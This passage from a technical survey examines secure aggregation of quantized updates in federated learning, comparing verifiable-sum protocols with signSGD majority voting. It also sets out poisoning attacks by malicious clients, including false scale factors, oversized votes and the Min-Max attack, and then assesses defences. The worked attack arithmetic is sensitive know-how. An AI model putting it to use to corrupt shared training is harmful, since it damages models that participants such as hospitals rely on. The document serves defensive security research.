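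Roy Chowdhury and colleagues accept this drawback because they consider two independent servers unrealistic for federated learning. If Meta trains a model on its users' data, a second company would have to do half the computation, with little reason to do so unless it wanted the model too. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh suggest pairs such as an app store and an app's developer, or a company and its external auditor. Companies have made such arrangements for statistics. According to Jaffe, Mozilla has reimplemented Prio for browser data, and Apple and Google have used it in their Covid exposure notification system. These uses show that organizations will share the work of adding up short reports, but training a large model takes far more computation and traffic in every round.

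### Does low precision make the check cheaper?

Quantization makes it simpler to check that values are in range. In a proof like Prio's, checking a binary entry takes one multiplication, a ternary entry takes two and an 8-bit entry takes eight. Quantization also sets the limit, which a server that receives full-precision updates has to estimate.

But low precision hardly reduces the size of the hidden entries. In RoFL, the pair for one entry takes 64 bytes whether the entry has 2 bits or 32. In Prio, a share of even a single bit is as long as the prime. The table compares the upload for the 24,330 parameters of the MNIST network. The figures for Prio follow from the lengths of its shares and its original proof, and the figure for RoFL assumes 192 bytes per entry, as in its test.

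| Form of the update | Upload per client |
|---|---|
| One-bit entries with exclusive-or shares | 3 KB |
| Ternary entries without protection | 6 KB |
| Full precision without protection | 97 KB |
| Prio's shares with an 87-bit prime, without a proof | 265 KB |
| Prio's shares with a proof for ternary entries | 1.3 MB |
| RoFL's pairs and proofs | 4.7 MB |

By this measure, the proofs use more bandwidth than quantization saves. A client using RoFL would send 48 times as much data as one sending an unprotected, full-precision update. The exclusive-or encoding is the only one in the table that keeps the saving, and it relies on several servers to do so.

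Newer proofs are much shorter. Jaffe's comparison of the methods includes a later version of Prio's proofs whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of multiplications instead of the number itself. Using this version would remove most of the 1.3 MB, but the 265 KB of shares would remain.

ACORN, a single-server system that Bell and colleagues published in 2023, reduces proof overhead by having clients commit to many entries at once instead of one at a time. Clients prove limits on single entries or on the norm, and the added traffic is small compared with the masked update. The masked update is still larger than the quantized one, as in any masking protocol, but the proof need not be the main source of overhead. *ByzSFL* (2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to rules that limit malicious clients' influence.

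### A common specification for checked sums

Prio's approach is close to becoming a published internet specification. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026) defines Prio3, which keeps Prio's framework and uses more efficient proofs. One of its five variants adds up vectors of whole numbers within a fixed range. That variant could handle ternary updates if clients sent 0, 1 and 2 instead of −1, 0 and 1, and the servers subtracted the number of clients from each total.

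A January 2026 revision halved the data needed to express a range, to about one number per bit. The small range of quantized updates therefore helps here too, though each number is much longer than a bit.

The document also describes a simpler protocol without proofs, in which the servers add up whatever they receive. Barnes and colleagues warn that malicious clients can disrupt this protocol with invalid values, but they consider it acceptable in some cases, such as when the client's software runs in a protected part of the processor that the device's owner cannot tamper with.

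The Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), a sister body of the organization that sets internet standards, has been developing *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026) since 2022. According to the IRTF's record, a final call for comments in June and July 2026 raised no major concerns, and a 22nd revision followed on 14 August. The steering group opened its poll on 18 October, and three members had entered "No Objection" by 29 October. The final version, which the IRTF had not published by mid-November, is to be an informational document, so it will give developers a common design but will not be an official internet standard. Two public implementations already exist, one of them in Cloudflare's cryptographic library.

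## How much damage can clients do with allowed values only?

Even if an encoding or a proof ensures that every entry in the sum is −1, 0 or 1, a malicious client can choose which of these values to send, and in many systems it also chooses the scale factor that multiplies them. With 25 clients, one false sign moves the mean by at most 0.08, so an attack that uses only signs needs several malicious clients, or entries on which the honest clients barely agree. The effect of a false scale factor has no such limit, and one client can do as much damage with it as with an entry of 50.

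### Majority vote against attackers who act alone

The tolerance of sign-based training is best understood for a rule that Bernstein, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant*, studied. Each client $m$ computes a gradient $\tilde g_m$ on a small batch of its data and sends only the sign of each entry. The server adds up the signs and sends back the sign of each total, and every client then moves each parameter by the same small step $\eta$:

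$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\sum_{m} \mathrm{sign}(\tilde g_m)\right)$$

Each entry takes one bit in both directions, and nobody sends a scale factor.

"signSGD with Majority Vote is Communication Efficient and Fault Tolerant" proves that training still converges if fewer than half of the clients are "blind" attackers, although the guarantee weakens as their share approaches one half. A blind attacker may multiply each entry of its gradient by any number but has to choose the numbers before it sees the gradient. It can inflate its gradient, randomize the signs or invert them all.

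The limit is so high because an attacker who inverts its own gradient sometimes helps. Let $p$ be the chance that an honest client has the sign of an entry right, and $\alpha$ the attackers' share. An attacker's gradient is as noisy as anyone else's, so its inverted vote is right with probability $1 - p$. The expected share of correct votes is

$$(1-\alpha)\,p + \alpha\,(1-p) = \tfrac12 + (1 - 2\alpha)\left(p - \tfrac12\right)$$

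which stays above one half as long as $p$ is above one half and $\alpha$ is below it. Random votes are weaker still because they are right half of the time, which fits the harmless random changes in Ma and colleagues' control.

Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a large image classifier, on ImageNet using seven machines, some of which inverted their signs. The network still learned when three of the seven did this. Training became slightly unstable at that point, but a smaller step size stabilized it.

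### Attackers who know the gradient and vote together

*On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (Mengoli, Moll and colleagues, 2025) considers much stronger attackers, who know the true gradient, see every honest client's gradient and coordinate their votes. Even these attackers can only vote 1 or −1, so they control only the number of wrong votes. They do the most harm in any one round by all voting against the true sign in every entry. This argument does not cover attackers who can plan ahead by computing how the model will develop over many rounds.

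The correct votes now come only from honest clients. With $Q$ clients in total, the number of correct votes $Z$ follows a binomial distribution with $(1-\alpha)Q$ trials and success probability $p$. On average, the honest side wins if

$$(1-\alpha)\,Q\,p > \frac{Q}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \alpha < 1 - \frac{1}{2p}$$

Mengoli and colleagues then use Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, to bound the chance of losing the vote:

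$$P\left(Z < \frac{Q}{2}\right) \le \frac{1}{2\sqrt{Q}} \cdot \frac{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)\,p\,(1-p)}}{(1-\alpha)\,p - \frac12}$$

The last step of the proof weights each lost vote by the size of the gradient entry. Honest clients are most often wrong about small entries, where a wrong step does little harm. Using this weighted sum in Bernstein and colleagues' convergence proof shows that the gradient shrinks towards zero as training continues. The model therefore settles, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will be accurate. Akoun and Meyer (2022) had published the same limit on $\alpha$ three years earlier in *signSGD*, with a shorter proof.

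If honest clients are always right, the system tolerates any share of attackers below one half. If each honest client is right with probability $p = 0.6$, it tolerates less than 16.7%. With 25 clients, four attackers leave 21 honest clients and 21 × 0.6 = 12.6 expected correct votes, just above the threshold of 12.5. A fifth attacker lowers the expected number to 12, below the threshold. But the system would tolerate 11 blind attackers, since the expected number of correct votes would still be 12.8.

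Winning on average is a weak guarantee with so few clients. Without attackers, the vote of the 25 clients gets an entry right 85% of the time. This drops to 52% with four attackers and 42% with five. For four attackers, the inequality above bounds the failure probability by 11, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The bound becomes useful only with many more clients or a wider margin. With 2,500 clients, 16% of them still attackers, the vote is right about two thirds of the time.

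The same condition applies if the server averages the signs without rounding, because the average and the vote always have the same sign. Attackers who are too few to reverse the training can still slow it. Without attackers, the average is 0.2 in the right direction. With four, it is (12.6 − 12.4) / 25 = 0.008, so the model moves at a twenty-fifth of its normal speed.

### Why honest clients are often wrong

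A client estimates the gradient from a few of its examples, so each entry of the estimate contains random noise. The chance that an entry has the right sign depends on how large its true value is compared with the noise. The table assumes the noise follows a bell curve.

| Chance that an honest client is right | True entry divided by the noise | Attackers' share must stay below | Most attackers among 25 clients |
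|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 44.4% | 11 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 37.5% | 9 |
| 0.7 | 0.52 | 28.6% | 7 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 16.7% | 4 |
| 0.52 | 0.05 | 3.8% | 0 |

In Mengoli and colleagues' formula, the tolerated share falls faster as $p$ approaches one half, although they describe it as growing linearly with $p$. Lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.9 reduces the share by 5.6 percentage points, while lowering it from 0.6 to 0.5 reduces it by 16.7 points, to zero.

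Gradients shrink as a model approaches a good solution, while the noise remains. Bernstein and colleagues measured this while training ResNet-18, a smaller image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. By about the 40th pass through the data, every entry of the gradient had fallen below 1.15 times its noise and stayed there for the rest of training. At that ratio, their proof guarantees that a client has the sign right at least five times out of six, which gives a tolerance of 40%. At lower ratios, the guarantee steadily weakens.

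The theorem's condition therefore can't hold until the end of training for any fixed share of attackers. Mengoli and colleagues acknowledge that attackers can exploit small gradients. If a fifth of the clients attack, $p$ has to exceed 0.625, which requires a gradient entry about a third as large as its noise. Below that size, the attackers win more often than not and push the parameter away from its best value. The gradient then grows until the honest clients win again. Attackers too few to stop the early training could still prevent the fine adjustments at the end.

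Differences between the clients' data can lower $p$ even without noise. If 13 of 25 hospitals would benefit from increasing a parameter and the other 12 from decreasing it, one of the 13 can reverse the vote by switching sides. The majority can also be wrong without any attacker. Bernstein and colleagues give the example of a gradient entry that is 50 with probability 0.1 and −1 with probability 0.9, so its average is 4.1 but its sign is usually negative. Ten hospitals could produce the same pattern if one treats a rare disease and has a gradient of 50 while the other nine have −1. Both convergence proofs exclude such cases by assuming that every client's gradient varies symmetrically around the same true value.

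### Honest clients abstain, and attackers do not

Ternary updates make coordinated attackers stronger, because an honest client often sends 0 and an attacker never has to. Let $v$ be the average vote of an honest client in the right direction. The honest side wins on average if $(1-\alpha)\,v > \alpha$, so

$$\alpha < \frac{v}{1+v}$$

For votes of 1 and −1, $v$ is $2p - 1$ and the formula gives the same limit as before. Under TernGrad's random rounding, $v$ is the entry's magnitude divided by the largest magnitude in its layer. For the vector (0.8, −0.4, 0.1, −0.2), $v$ is 1, 0.5, 0.125 and 0.25. If all honest clients have this gradient, the attackers' share has to stay below 50%, 33%, 11% and 20% respectively. Three attackers among 25 clients could reverse the third entry on average.

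If the same clients sent plain signs, their signs would all agree, and 12 attackers could not change any entry. So the random rounding that makes a ternary update correct on average also makes its smaller entries easier to reverse, and most entries in a large layer are much smaller than the largest one.

*TernaryVote* (2024) adds more randomness to protect privacy. For a gradient entry $u$, an honest client sends 1 with probability $(A+u)/(2B)$, −1 with probability $(A-u)/(2B)$, and 0 otherwise, where $A$ and $B$ are the same for all clients. The average honest vote is $u/B$. One of the paper's convergence theorems requires $B$ to be at least twice $A$, so honest clients send 0 at least half of the time. If $u/B$ is 0.05, coordinated attackers need to control only about 5% of the clients to cancel the honest votes.

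### What happened on MNIST

Mengoli and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with 27 clients. The attackers did not know the true gradient, so they estimated its signs by a majority vote over their own gradients, and all sent the opposite signs.

| Images per client in each step | Steps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 500 | no convergence with more than 33% attackers |
| 256 | 200 | no convergence with 48% attackers |
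| 512 | 200 | convergence with up to 48% attackers |

Larger batches average out more of the noise, so honest clients get more signs right. A batch four times as large doubles the ratio of the gradient to its noise. The results support the theory's main prediction, that tolerance depends on honest clients' accuracy, but each result comes from a single run.

The result for batches of 512 is better than the theorem suggests. With 13 attackers and 14 honest clients, one mistake by an honest client loses the vote, and the formula requires $p$ to be above 0.96. The honest clients were probably not this accurate in every entry. But the attackers were weaker than the theorem assumes, since they could also misjudge a sign, and a network can learn even if some of its less important parameters move the wrong way.

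Akoun and Meyer let attackers see the honest votes before casting their own, which secure aggregation would prevent. Where the attackers could change the outcome, they aimed for a tie, which leaves the parameter unchanged. On MNIST, signSGD became less accurate when more than 30% of clients were such attackers, but it still learned.

A version of signSGD with momentum, in which each client votes with the sign of a running average of its recent gradients, stayed about as accurate as ordinary training when close to 50% of clients were attackers. If the true gradient hardly changes from round to round, this running average reduces the noise by a factor of about 4.4. That would raise $p$ from 0.6 to about 0.87, and the tolerated share of attackers from 16.7% to 42%. Mengoli and colleagues also used momentum in their MNIST runs, so their results may be better than plain signSGD would achieve.

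Hiding the updates does little to stop the attack in Mengoli and colleagues' experiment, because the attackers used only their own data. They needed to know the direction of the gradient, not how the other clients voted.

### One client with 25 votes

All these limits assume that each client has one vote per entry. Secure aggregation does not guarantee this, because the server takes the sign of a sum whose parts it cannot see. Suppose 24 honest clients all vote 1 and the last client sends −25:

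$$24 \times 1 + (-25) = -1$$

One client has made the server announce −1, although the other 24 all voted 1. The sum of −1 looks normal because 12 votes of 1 and 13 of −1 would also produce it.

Taking the sign makes this worse. In a plain average, the entry would be −0.04 and the model would barely move. The vote turns that into a full step in the wrong direction. But the attacker gains nothing by sending −1,000, because no vote can move a parameter by more than $\eta$ in a round.

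Real protocols can represent the value −25. In *Efficient Sparse Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Beguier, Andreux and Tramel (2020) add up the signs of $C$ clients modulo $2C + 1$, which is 51 for 25 clients. If the server used the sign of each sum as the majority vote, a client that sent −25 in every entry would reverse both positive and negative majorities, just as adding 25 reverses a hidden average. The tolerance theorems therefore apply to hidden updates only if an encoding or a proof limits each client to one vote.

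### Legal entries with a false scale factor

A majority vote discards all magnitudes. Systems that keep them usually let each client report a scale factor, and a client can lie about it while every entry it sends is legal. Suppose 24 honest clients send 1 with a scale factor of 0.1, and one malicious client sends −1 with a scale factor of 50. If the server multiplies each client's entries by that client's factor and takes the average, the result is

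$$\frac{24 \times 0.1 - 50}{25} \approx -1.9$$

instead of 0.1. Any factor above 2.4 would have been enough to change the sign.

Cheating with a false scale factor also requires altering fewer values than cheating with out-of-range entries. In Ma and colleagues' main experiment, the attacker altered 600 entries. A scale factor applies to a whole layer, so one false number gives the attacker control over every entry in that layer, and the attacker's ternary entries determine the direction in which each one moves.

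If the server can read the scale factors, the attack is easy to notice. In *Communication-Efficient and Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Error Feedback* (Ghosh, Maity and colleagues, 2019), each client sends the norm of its gradient along with the compressed entries, and the server discards the clients with the largest norms. The server has to know roughly how many attackers there are, because it must discard a larger share of clients than the attackers make up. The method does not stop a client that only flips its signs, because this leaves the norm unchanged. *BROADCAST* (Zhu and Ling, 2021) assumes that attackers follow the compression rule, since the server would otherwise recognize them easily. That assumption fails when cryptography hides the scale factors.

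A shared scale factor helps only if no client can influence it. In *One-Bit Model Aggregation for Differentially Private and Byzantine-Robust Personalized Federated Learning* (2025), the server counts how many of $M$ clients sent a 1 for an entry and multiplies the result by a bound $b$ that is the same for everyone:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{2N_1 - M}{M}\, b$$

where $N_1$ is the count. One client can change $\hat\theta$ by at most $2b/M$, which is 0.008 for 25 clients and a bound of 0.1.

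TernGrad's rule is riskier because all clients use the largest scale factor that anyone reports. If a malicious client reports 50, an honest client rounds an entry of 0.1 to 1 with a probability of only 0.002. About 95% of the time, all 24 honest clients send 0 and the parameter does not move. Otherwise it usually receives a gradient of 50/25 = 2, which is 20 times too large. If all 24,330 gradient entries of the MNIST network were 0.1, about 1,140 parameters would move too far in each round and the rest would not move. All the damage would come from honest clients following the protocol. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues point out that clients can find the largest factor with a secure computation, but this would also hide who reported it.

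### How one false factor stretches everyone's update

ScionFL's shortcut of averaging the entries and the scale factors separately comes from Beguier and colleagues, who call it SepAgg, for separate aggregation. For entries $D_i$ and scale factors $s_i$, it gives

$$U = \frac{1}{C^2} \left(\sum_{i=1}^{C} s_i\right) \left(\sum_{i=1}^{C} D_i\right)$$

They show that this is close to the true average if the clients' updates have similar norms, but do not prove that training converges. In tests with five honest clients, it reached the target accuracy in as many rounds as exact averaging, 17 on MNIST and 110 on CIFAR-10.

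With SepAgg, a false factor multiplies the honest clients' entries as well as the attacker's. In the earlier example, the mean of the scale factors is (24 × 0.1 + 50) / 25 ≈ 2.1, and the mean of the entries is (24 − 1) / 25 = 0.92. The result is 1.9, where exact averaging gave −1.9. The honest clients still determine the direction, but the step is about 19 times too long. In general, if the honest factors are all $s$ and one client reports $S$, the whole update stretches by

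$$1 + \frac{S - s}{C s}$$

which is about 21 here. The attacker cannot choose where the model goes, but it can make the model overshoot. Suppose a normal step would bring a parameter halfway to its best value. A step 21 times as long takes it past that value, to a point about 9.5 times as far away on the other side.

The damage depends on whether the clients send weights or gradients. If they send weights, the false factor multiplies all the weights in the layer by the same positive number. In a network with ReLU activations and no bias terms, every output then grows by the same factor, so the highest score stays the highest and the network gives the same answers. SepAgg is therefore more dangerous with gradients than with weights.

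An attacker can also make the total too small. Beguier and colleagues represent scale factors as non-negative numbers that wrap round at a 32-bit modulus, so a client can subtract from the total by sending a number close to the modulus. If the honest factors add up to 2.4 and the attacker subtracts 2.3, training slows to a twenty-fifth of its normal speed. If the attacker subtracts slightly more than 2.4, the total wraps round to a very large number.

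Beguier and colleagues accept that their protocol gives correct results only if everyone follows it. They designed it for fewer than ten medical institutions, which want a good model and so have little reason to ruin it. ScionFL applies the same shortcut to phones, where some clients are expected to be malicious.

### Readable entries, encrypted scale factors

Zhu and colleagues encrypt only the scale factors and let the server read the ternary entries. Each client then encrypts one number per layer instead of thousands, and uploads about 0.4 MB for a network with 1.6 million parameters, compared with 595 MB if it encrypts every parameter. They argue that the ternary entries reveal only part of the gradient's signs, but signs can be enough to reconstruct recognizable images.

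This arrangement reverses what the server can check under masking. The server can reject an entry of 25 and count one vote per client, but it can't check the encrypted scale factor. It adds up the ternary entries and multiplies the sum by the weighted mean of the encrypted factors, as in SepAgg. With 20 equally weighted clients and honest factors of 0.05, a client that encrypts a factor of 20 raises the mean to about 1.05, which makes the update about 21 times as large. The server also can't check the clients' weights, because each client applies its own before encrypting. The protocol detects malicious clients only if they cheat while the clients are generating the encryption keys.

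The decryption method happens to limit the attack in some settings. With a ten-bit encoding, the server uses a shortcut that works only for small totals. If there are 20 clients, it cannot recover a mean factor above about 0.27, which limits the stretch to about five in this example. With longer encodings, the server tries every possible total from zero upwards until it finds the right one. A client could then stop the training by encrypting a number negative enough to make the total negative, because the search would not end in any realistic time.

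No published experiment appears to test a client that sends legal entries with a false scale factor under secure aggregation, so these examples rest on arithmetic alone. Researchers have run related tests on updates that the server can read. *FedSECA* (2024) includes an attack that multiplies full-precision gradients by ten, which can make them explode and destabilize training. In *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026), attackers multiplied their messages by −2 and then compressed them correctly, and plain averaging performed worst of the methods compared. That test doesn't isolate the effect of a false scale factor, because it changed the sign of the messages as well as their size, and it compressed them by sending only some of the entries instead of rounding them.

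## What limits in-range attacks on hidden, quantized updates?

A server can compare updates to look for clients that send harmful but allowed values, since a harmful update often has a larger norm than the others or points in a different direction. But a careful attacker keeps its updates within the normal variation among honest clients' updates, and secure aggregation hides the individual updates the server would need to compare.

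### An attack that resembles an honest update

The Min-Max attack, which Shejwalkar and Houmansadr published in 2021, gives colluding clients a precise rule for staying inconspicuous. They first train on clean data of their own to obtain updates $g_1, \dots, g_n$ that resemble those of honest clients. Starting from the average $\bar g$, they then move in a harmful direction $u$, such as straight against the average, as far as this condition allows:

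$$g_{mal} = \bar g + \gamma u, \qquad \max_i \|g_{mal} - g_i\| \le \max_{i,j} \|g_i - g_j\|$$

The malicious update is then no farther from any honest update than the two most different honest updates are from each other.

Suppose each honest update is the true gradient plus random noise of length $r$. With many thousands of entries, two clients' noise vectors are almost perpendicular, so their updates are about $\sqrt{2}\,r$ apart. A malicious update at distance $\gamma$ from the true gradient is about $\sqrt{\gamma^2 + r^2}$ from each honest one, so the condition holds up to $\gamma = r$. A colluder's update can therefore be as far from the true gradient as an honest one. The honest errors largely cancel in the average, but the colluders' errors all point in the same direction. If colluders make up a fifth of the clients and each shifts its update by $r$ directly against the gradient, they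 shift the average by $0.2r$, which reverses its direction when the true gradient is shorter than $0.2r$.

### The attack on ScionFL

Ben-Itzhak and colleagues tested this attack on ScionFL, their multi-server system with one-bit updates. They trained ResNet9, an image classifier with 4.9 million parameters, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, ten of them malicious. Ten randomly chosen clients took part in each round, and each trained for ten steps on batches of 128 images. They tested uncompressed updates and two kinds of one-bit update. Both kinds even out the entries before rounding, one with a random rotation and the other with Kashin's representation, a slightly longer encoding.

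Without a defence, the attack lowered validation accuracy by up to 20%, and quantization made little difference. On VGG11, another image classifier, the worst drop was 36.8%, but large drops were less common. Accuracy fell by about 10% or more in 15% of rounds without compression, a third of rounds with Kashin's representation, and very few rounds with the rotation. So one-bit rounding can help or hinder the attacker, depending on which transform precedes it.

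The attack had little effect when only 1% of clients were malicious. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues cite earlier work that considers any larger share unrealistic in most settings. This test must have used more than 50 clients, since 1% of 50 is less than one client. The result is reassuring for systems with millions of phones, where an attacker would have to control tens of thousands to reach even a few per cent. But in a group of 25 hospitals, a single compromised member is already 4%.

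### Checking length and direction on hidden updates

Their defence, ScionFL-Aura, works in four steps:

1. The servers average all the updates, including any malicious ones, to get a reference direction.
2. They compute each update's length. If an update is more than three times as long as the average, they shrink its scale factors until it is exactly three times as long.
3. They measure the angle between each update and the reference, and discard the updates that deviate most.
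4. They average the rest.

All of this runs on secret shares, so no server reads an update. One-bit updates make the lengths easy to compute, because every entry is one of two extremes. If $N_0$ entries take the value $s_{min}$ and $N_1$ take the value $s_{max}$, the length is

$$\sqrt{N_0\, s_{min}^2 + N_1\, s_{max}^2}$$

Square roots and divisions are slow to compute on shares, so each client submits its own length and the reciprocal. The servers check the length by squaring it and the reciprocal by multiplying it by the length. They also compare each update with a single reference direction, which takes 500 comparisons for 500 clients instead of the 124,750 needed to compare every pair.

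In the ResNet9 test, the defence removed more than half of the malicious updates and limited the loss of accuracy to 7.7% with the rotation and 10.7% with Kashin's representation. On VGG11 with the rotation, an average of 0.28 malicious updates per round got through, compared with 2.24 without the defence, and accuracy stayed within 4% of normal in almost all rounds. With Kashin's representation, an average of 0.44 per round got through.

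Ben-Itzhak and colleagues argue that quantization helps the defender because the colluders craft an update just below the detection threshold, and random rounding then adds noise that pushes it over. This is plausible for the attack they tested, but a malicious client can instead try many roundings and send the one that looks most ordinary. Rounding also spreads the honest updates apart, so an attacker who measures distances after rounding can deviate further without standing out. The experiment did not include attackers who adapt to quantization in these ways.

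The servers also have to decide in advance how many updates to discard. In about 8% of rounds with this set-up, no malicious client takes part, so every update the servers discard comes from an honest client.

### A false scale factor can turn the filter around

The Min-Max attack keeps updates at a plausible length, so the test did not show how ScionFL-Aura handles the false scale factors described in the previous section. The published order of steps suggests that it handles them badly. Suppose nine honest updates of length 1 point the same way, and one malicious update of length 50 points the opposite way. The average length is 5.9, so the limit is 17.7, and the malicious update keeps more than a third of its length.

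The reference is worse, because the servers compute it before shortening any updates. The total is 9 − 50 = −41, which points in the attacker's direction, so the honest clients appear to deviate. If the servers discard the two most deviant updates, they remove two honest ones. The average of the remaining eight is then (7 − 17.7) / 8 ≈ −1.3 instead of 1.

The servers could prevent this by basing the limit on the median length, as RoFL does, and computing the reference after shortening the updates. The limit would then be 3 and the total would be 9 − 3 = 6, which is in the right direction. Computing a median on secret shares takes more work because the servers have to compare hidden numbers.

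### Learning whose votes to trust

When the server can read every vote, it can learn which clients are reliable. In the method of Park and Lee (2024), in *SignSGD with Federated Defense*, the server counts how often each client's signs differ from the final result. If a client's estimated error rate is $\hat p$, its future votes get the weight

$$w = \ln \frac{1 - \hat p}{\hat p}$$

A client whose votes are wrong 10% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one that votes at random gets 0. A client that is wrong 90% of the time gets −2.2, which means the server counts its votes in reverse, so an attacker who always inverts its signs ends up helping.

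Park and Lee tested this with 15 clients on MNIST and two sets of small photographs. When fewer than half of the clients inverted their signs, accuracy was almost the same as without an attack, while an unweighted majority vote did much worse as attackers were added. When nine clients inverted their signs, the method failed because the result it used as a reference was wrong. Random votes did the most damage because they contain no information the server can use.

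The same clients attacked throughout each run, but an attacker could behave well first. Suppose a client is wrong 20% of the time for 1,000 rounds, then starts inverting its signs, which makes it wrong 80% of the time. Because the estimated error rate is an average over all past rounds, it takes another 1,000 rounds to reach 50%, and until then the client's votes still get positive weight.

This method conflicts with secure aggregation because the server has to compare each client's signs with the result. Clients could multiply their votes by their own weights before masking them, but a malicious client would then choose its own weight. The method also needs clients that return often enough to build a record.

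### Giving several clients the same data

Copying data is another way to protect a vote. *Election Coding for Distributed Learning* (Sohn, Han and colleagues, 2020) describes a scheme in which several machines hold the same part of the training data. Each machine computes a sign for every part it holds and sends the majority of those signs to the server, which takes the majority of the signs it receives.

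In their code for five machines and one attacker, one machine holds part 1, another holds parts 2, 3 and 4, and the other three hold all five parts. Suppose three parts give 1 and two give −1. The three machines with all the data compute 1, and the attacker can corrupt one of them. The first two machines can't both get −1 from their parts, because that would take three parts giving −1. At least three of the five votes are therefore correct.

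This guarantee requires an average of 3.8 copies of each part here, and 10.2 copies with 15 machines and three attackers. Random assignment with only two or three copies does not provide this guarantee but worked well in practice. When Sohn and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the codes improved accuracy by 5–10% with few attackers and by 15–30% with many, such as six of 15.

Masks could hide the final vote in this scheme, but clients would have to hand over their data, whereas secure aggregation keeps even their updates private. Sohn and colleagues also assume that the machines are honest and that attackers only alter messages on the way to the server. A malicious hospital could supply false data, which the others would then copy.

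### What distances reveal, and whom they accuse

BREA, which So, Güler and Avestimehr published in 2020, checks hidden updates by the distances between them. Clients split their updates into shares, exchange the shares and compute on them, so the server learns only the distance between each pair of updates. The server then keeps the updates closest to their neighbours.

Distances between updates reveal less than the updates themselves, but they still leak information about clients' data. If each entry is 1 or −1, the squared distance between two updates is four times the number of entries in which they differ, so if the clients are hospitals, the server can tell which ones have similar patients. If one client tells the server what it sent, the server also learns how many entries of every other client's update differ from that known update.

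Distance tests also penalize honest clients with unusual data. The only hospital that treats a rare disease sends an update far from everyone else's, even though the model needs it. A test loose enough to accept this hospital's update also admits a Min-Max attacker, whose update stays as close to the group as that of the most unusual honest client.

Such tests can even leave the model less accurate than plain averaging does. In *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning*, Shome and Eiers (2026) ran the Min-Max attack on Fashion-MNIST with nine malicious clients among 25. Plain averaging still reached 82% accuracy, while Krum, a rule that keeps only the update closest to its neighbours, fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. On CIFAR-10, averaging reached only 19% and Krum 18%.

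Other systems test the sums of small groups of clients instead of comparing individual updates. *ClusterGuard* (Zhao, Wan and Guan) assigns clients to groups at random, applies secure aggregation within each group, and filters the group sums by length and direction. With 20% of clients malicious, accuracy stayed close to normal. The analysis assumes fewer attackers than groups, which guarantees at least one clean group. When 20% of clients are malicious, this assumption requires groups of fewer than five. With groups of four, about 59% of the groups would still contain an attacker, and sums over so few clients reveal a lot about each one.

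In *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the server instead tests whether the summed updates of a group of three clients improve or worsen the model. It scores the three together and regroups clients each round, so a malicious client builds up a bad record while its honest partners recover. SMTFL avoids direction tests because they can misjudge clients with unusual data, and because colluders can agree on a wrong direction. With 150 clients, it located over 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly accused at most 5% of the honest ones. If a quarter of the clients are malicious, that could exclude five or six honest participants. The attacks tested were fairly crude, such as random updates and false labels, and a subtle attack might change accuracy too little for the server to notice. Neither ClusterGuard nor SMTFL used updates limited to two or three values.

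A server can also test only the finished model. Ben-Itzhak and colleagues mention BaFFLe, in which some clients evaluate each new shared model. This works with any form of secure aggregation because nobody needs to see the individual updates, but for the same reason it can't show which clients spoiled a round.

### Recompression as a warning sign

CRAFT, the defence that Shome and Eiers propose, looks at how an update responds to compression. The clients send updates in a lossy format that keeps each entry within about 1% of its original value. The server decompresses them, rescales each entry by its median and typical spread across clients, and then compresses and decompresses the result again. It records five statistics:

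- the error relative to the update's length
- the change in direction
- the mean squared error
- the change in the share of entries near zero
- the compression ratio

Honest updates tend to produce similar statistics, so the server finds the tightest cluster that contains a majority of clients and gives each client a weight of $1/(1 + (2d)^4)$, where $d$ is its distance from the centre divided by the cluster's radius. A client at the edge of the cluster gets a weight of about 0.06, and a client three times as far from the centre gets less than 0.001. The server then takes a weighted median of each entry.

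Shome and Eiers tested six attacks on three datasets, again with nine of 25 clients malicious. CRAFT was the most accurate method in seven of the 18 attack-dataset combinations and within 1.7 percentage points of the best in the others. It reached 58% accuracy under the Min-Max attack on CIFAR-10. DnC, its closest competitor, was slightly more accurate in that case but requires a rough estimate of the number of attackers.

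In another test, the attacker adjusted the strength of one attack to do the most damage after CRAFT had assigned its weights. This made little difference on CIFAR-10 but noticeably lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST.

The main tests used clients with similar data, the case CRAFT is designed for. When Shome and Eiers made the clients' data less alike, the malicious clients' combined weight under Min-Max rose from 0.28% to 1.21%, still far below their 36% share of the group. That figure does not measure how much weight honest clients with unusual data lost.

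CRAFT can't run under ordinary secure aggregation because the server decompresses every update. Updates with only two or three values also probably wouldn't leave the same kind of signal, though Shome and Eiers did not test this. Suppose 25 clients each send 1 or −1 for every entry. The median of each entry is the majority vote, and more than half of the clients match it, so the typical spread is zero. CRAFT divides each client's difference from the median by this spread plus a tiny constant, so an entry becomes 0 where the client agrees with the majority and a huge number where it disagrees.

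The statistics would then mostly measure how often a client disagrees with the majority, which Park and Lee count directly. Without the rescaling, the statistics would be even less informative, because an update of 1s and −1s has no entries near zero and inverting every sign leaves its compression error unchanged.

Counting how often each client disagrees with the majority can expose a client that inverts every vote it casts, but an attacker can concentrate on the closest votes. Honest clients disagree with the majority almost half of the time in those votes, and an attacker who changes the result is counted as part of the majority.

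### Voting without revealing the tally

Masks hide each client's vote but reveal the tally, even though majority voting needs only the tally's sign. *TIERSECAGG* (Joo, Hong and Shin, 2026) identifies Hi-SAFE as the only earlier protocol designed to hide the tally in majority-vote training. Hi-SAFE assumes that all participants follow the rules and can't handle clients that drop out.

Such protocols turn the vote into a polynomial, because secret shares allow additions and multiplications but not a direct test of whether a number is positive. For three clients, the sum $x$ can be −3, −1, 1 or 3. With arithmetic that wraps round at 5, this polynomial gives the sign:

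$$F(x) = 2x^3 - x$$

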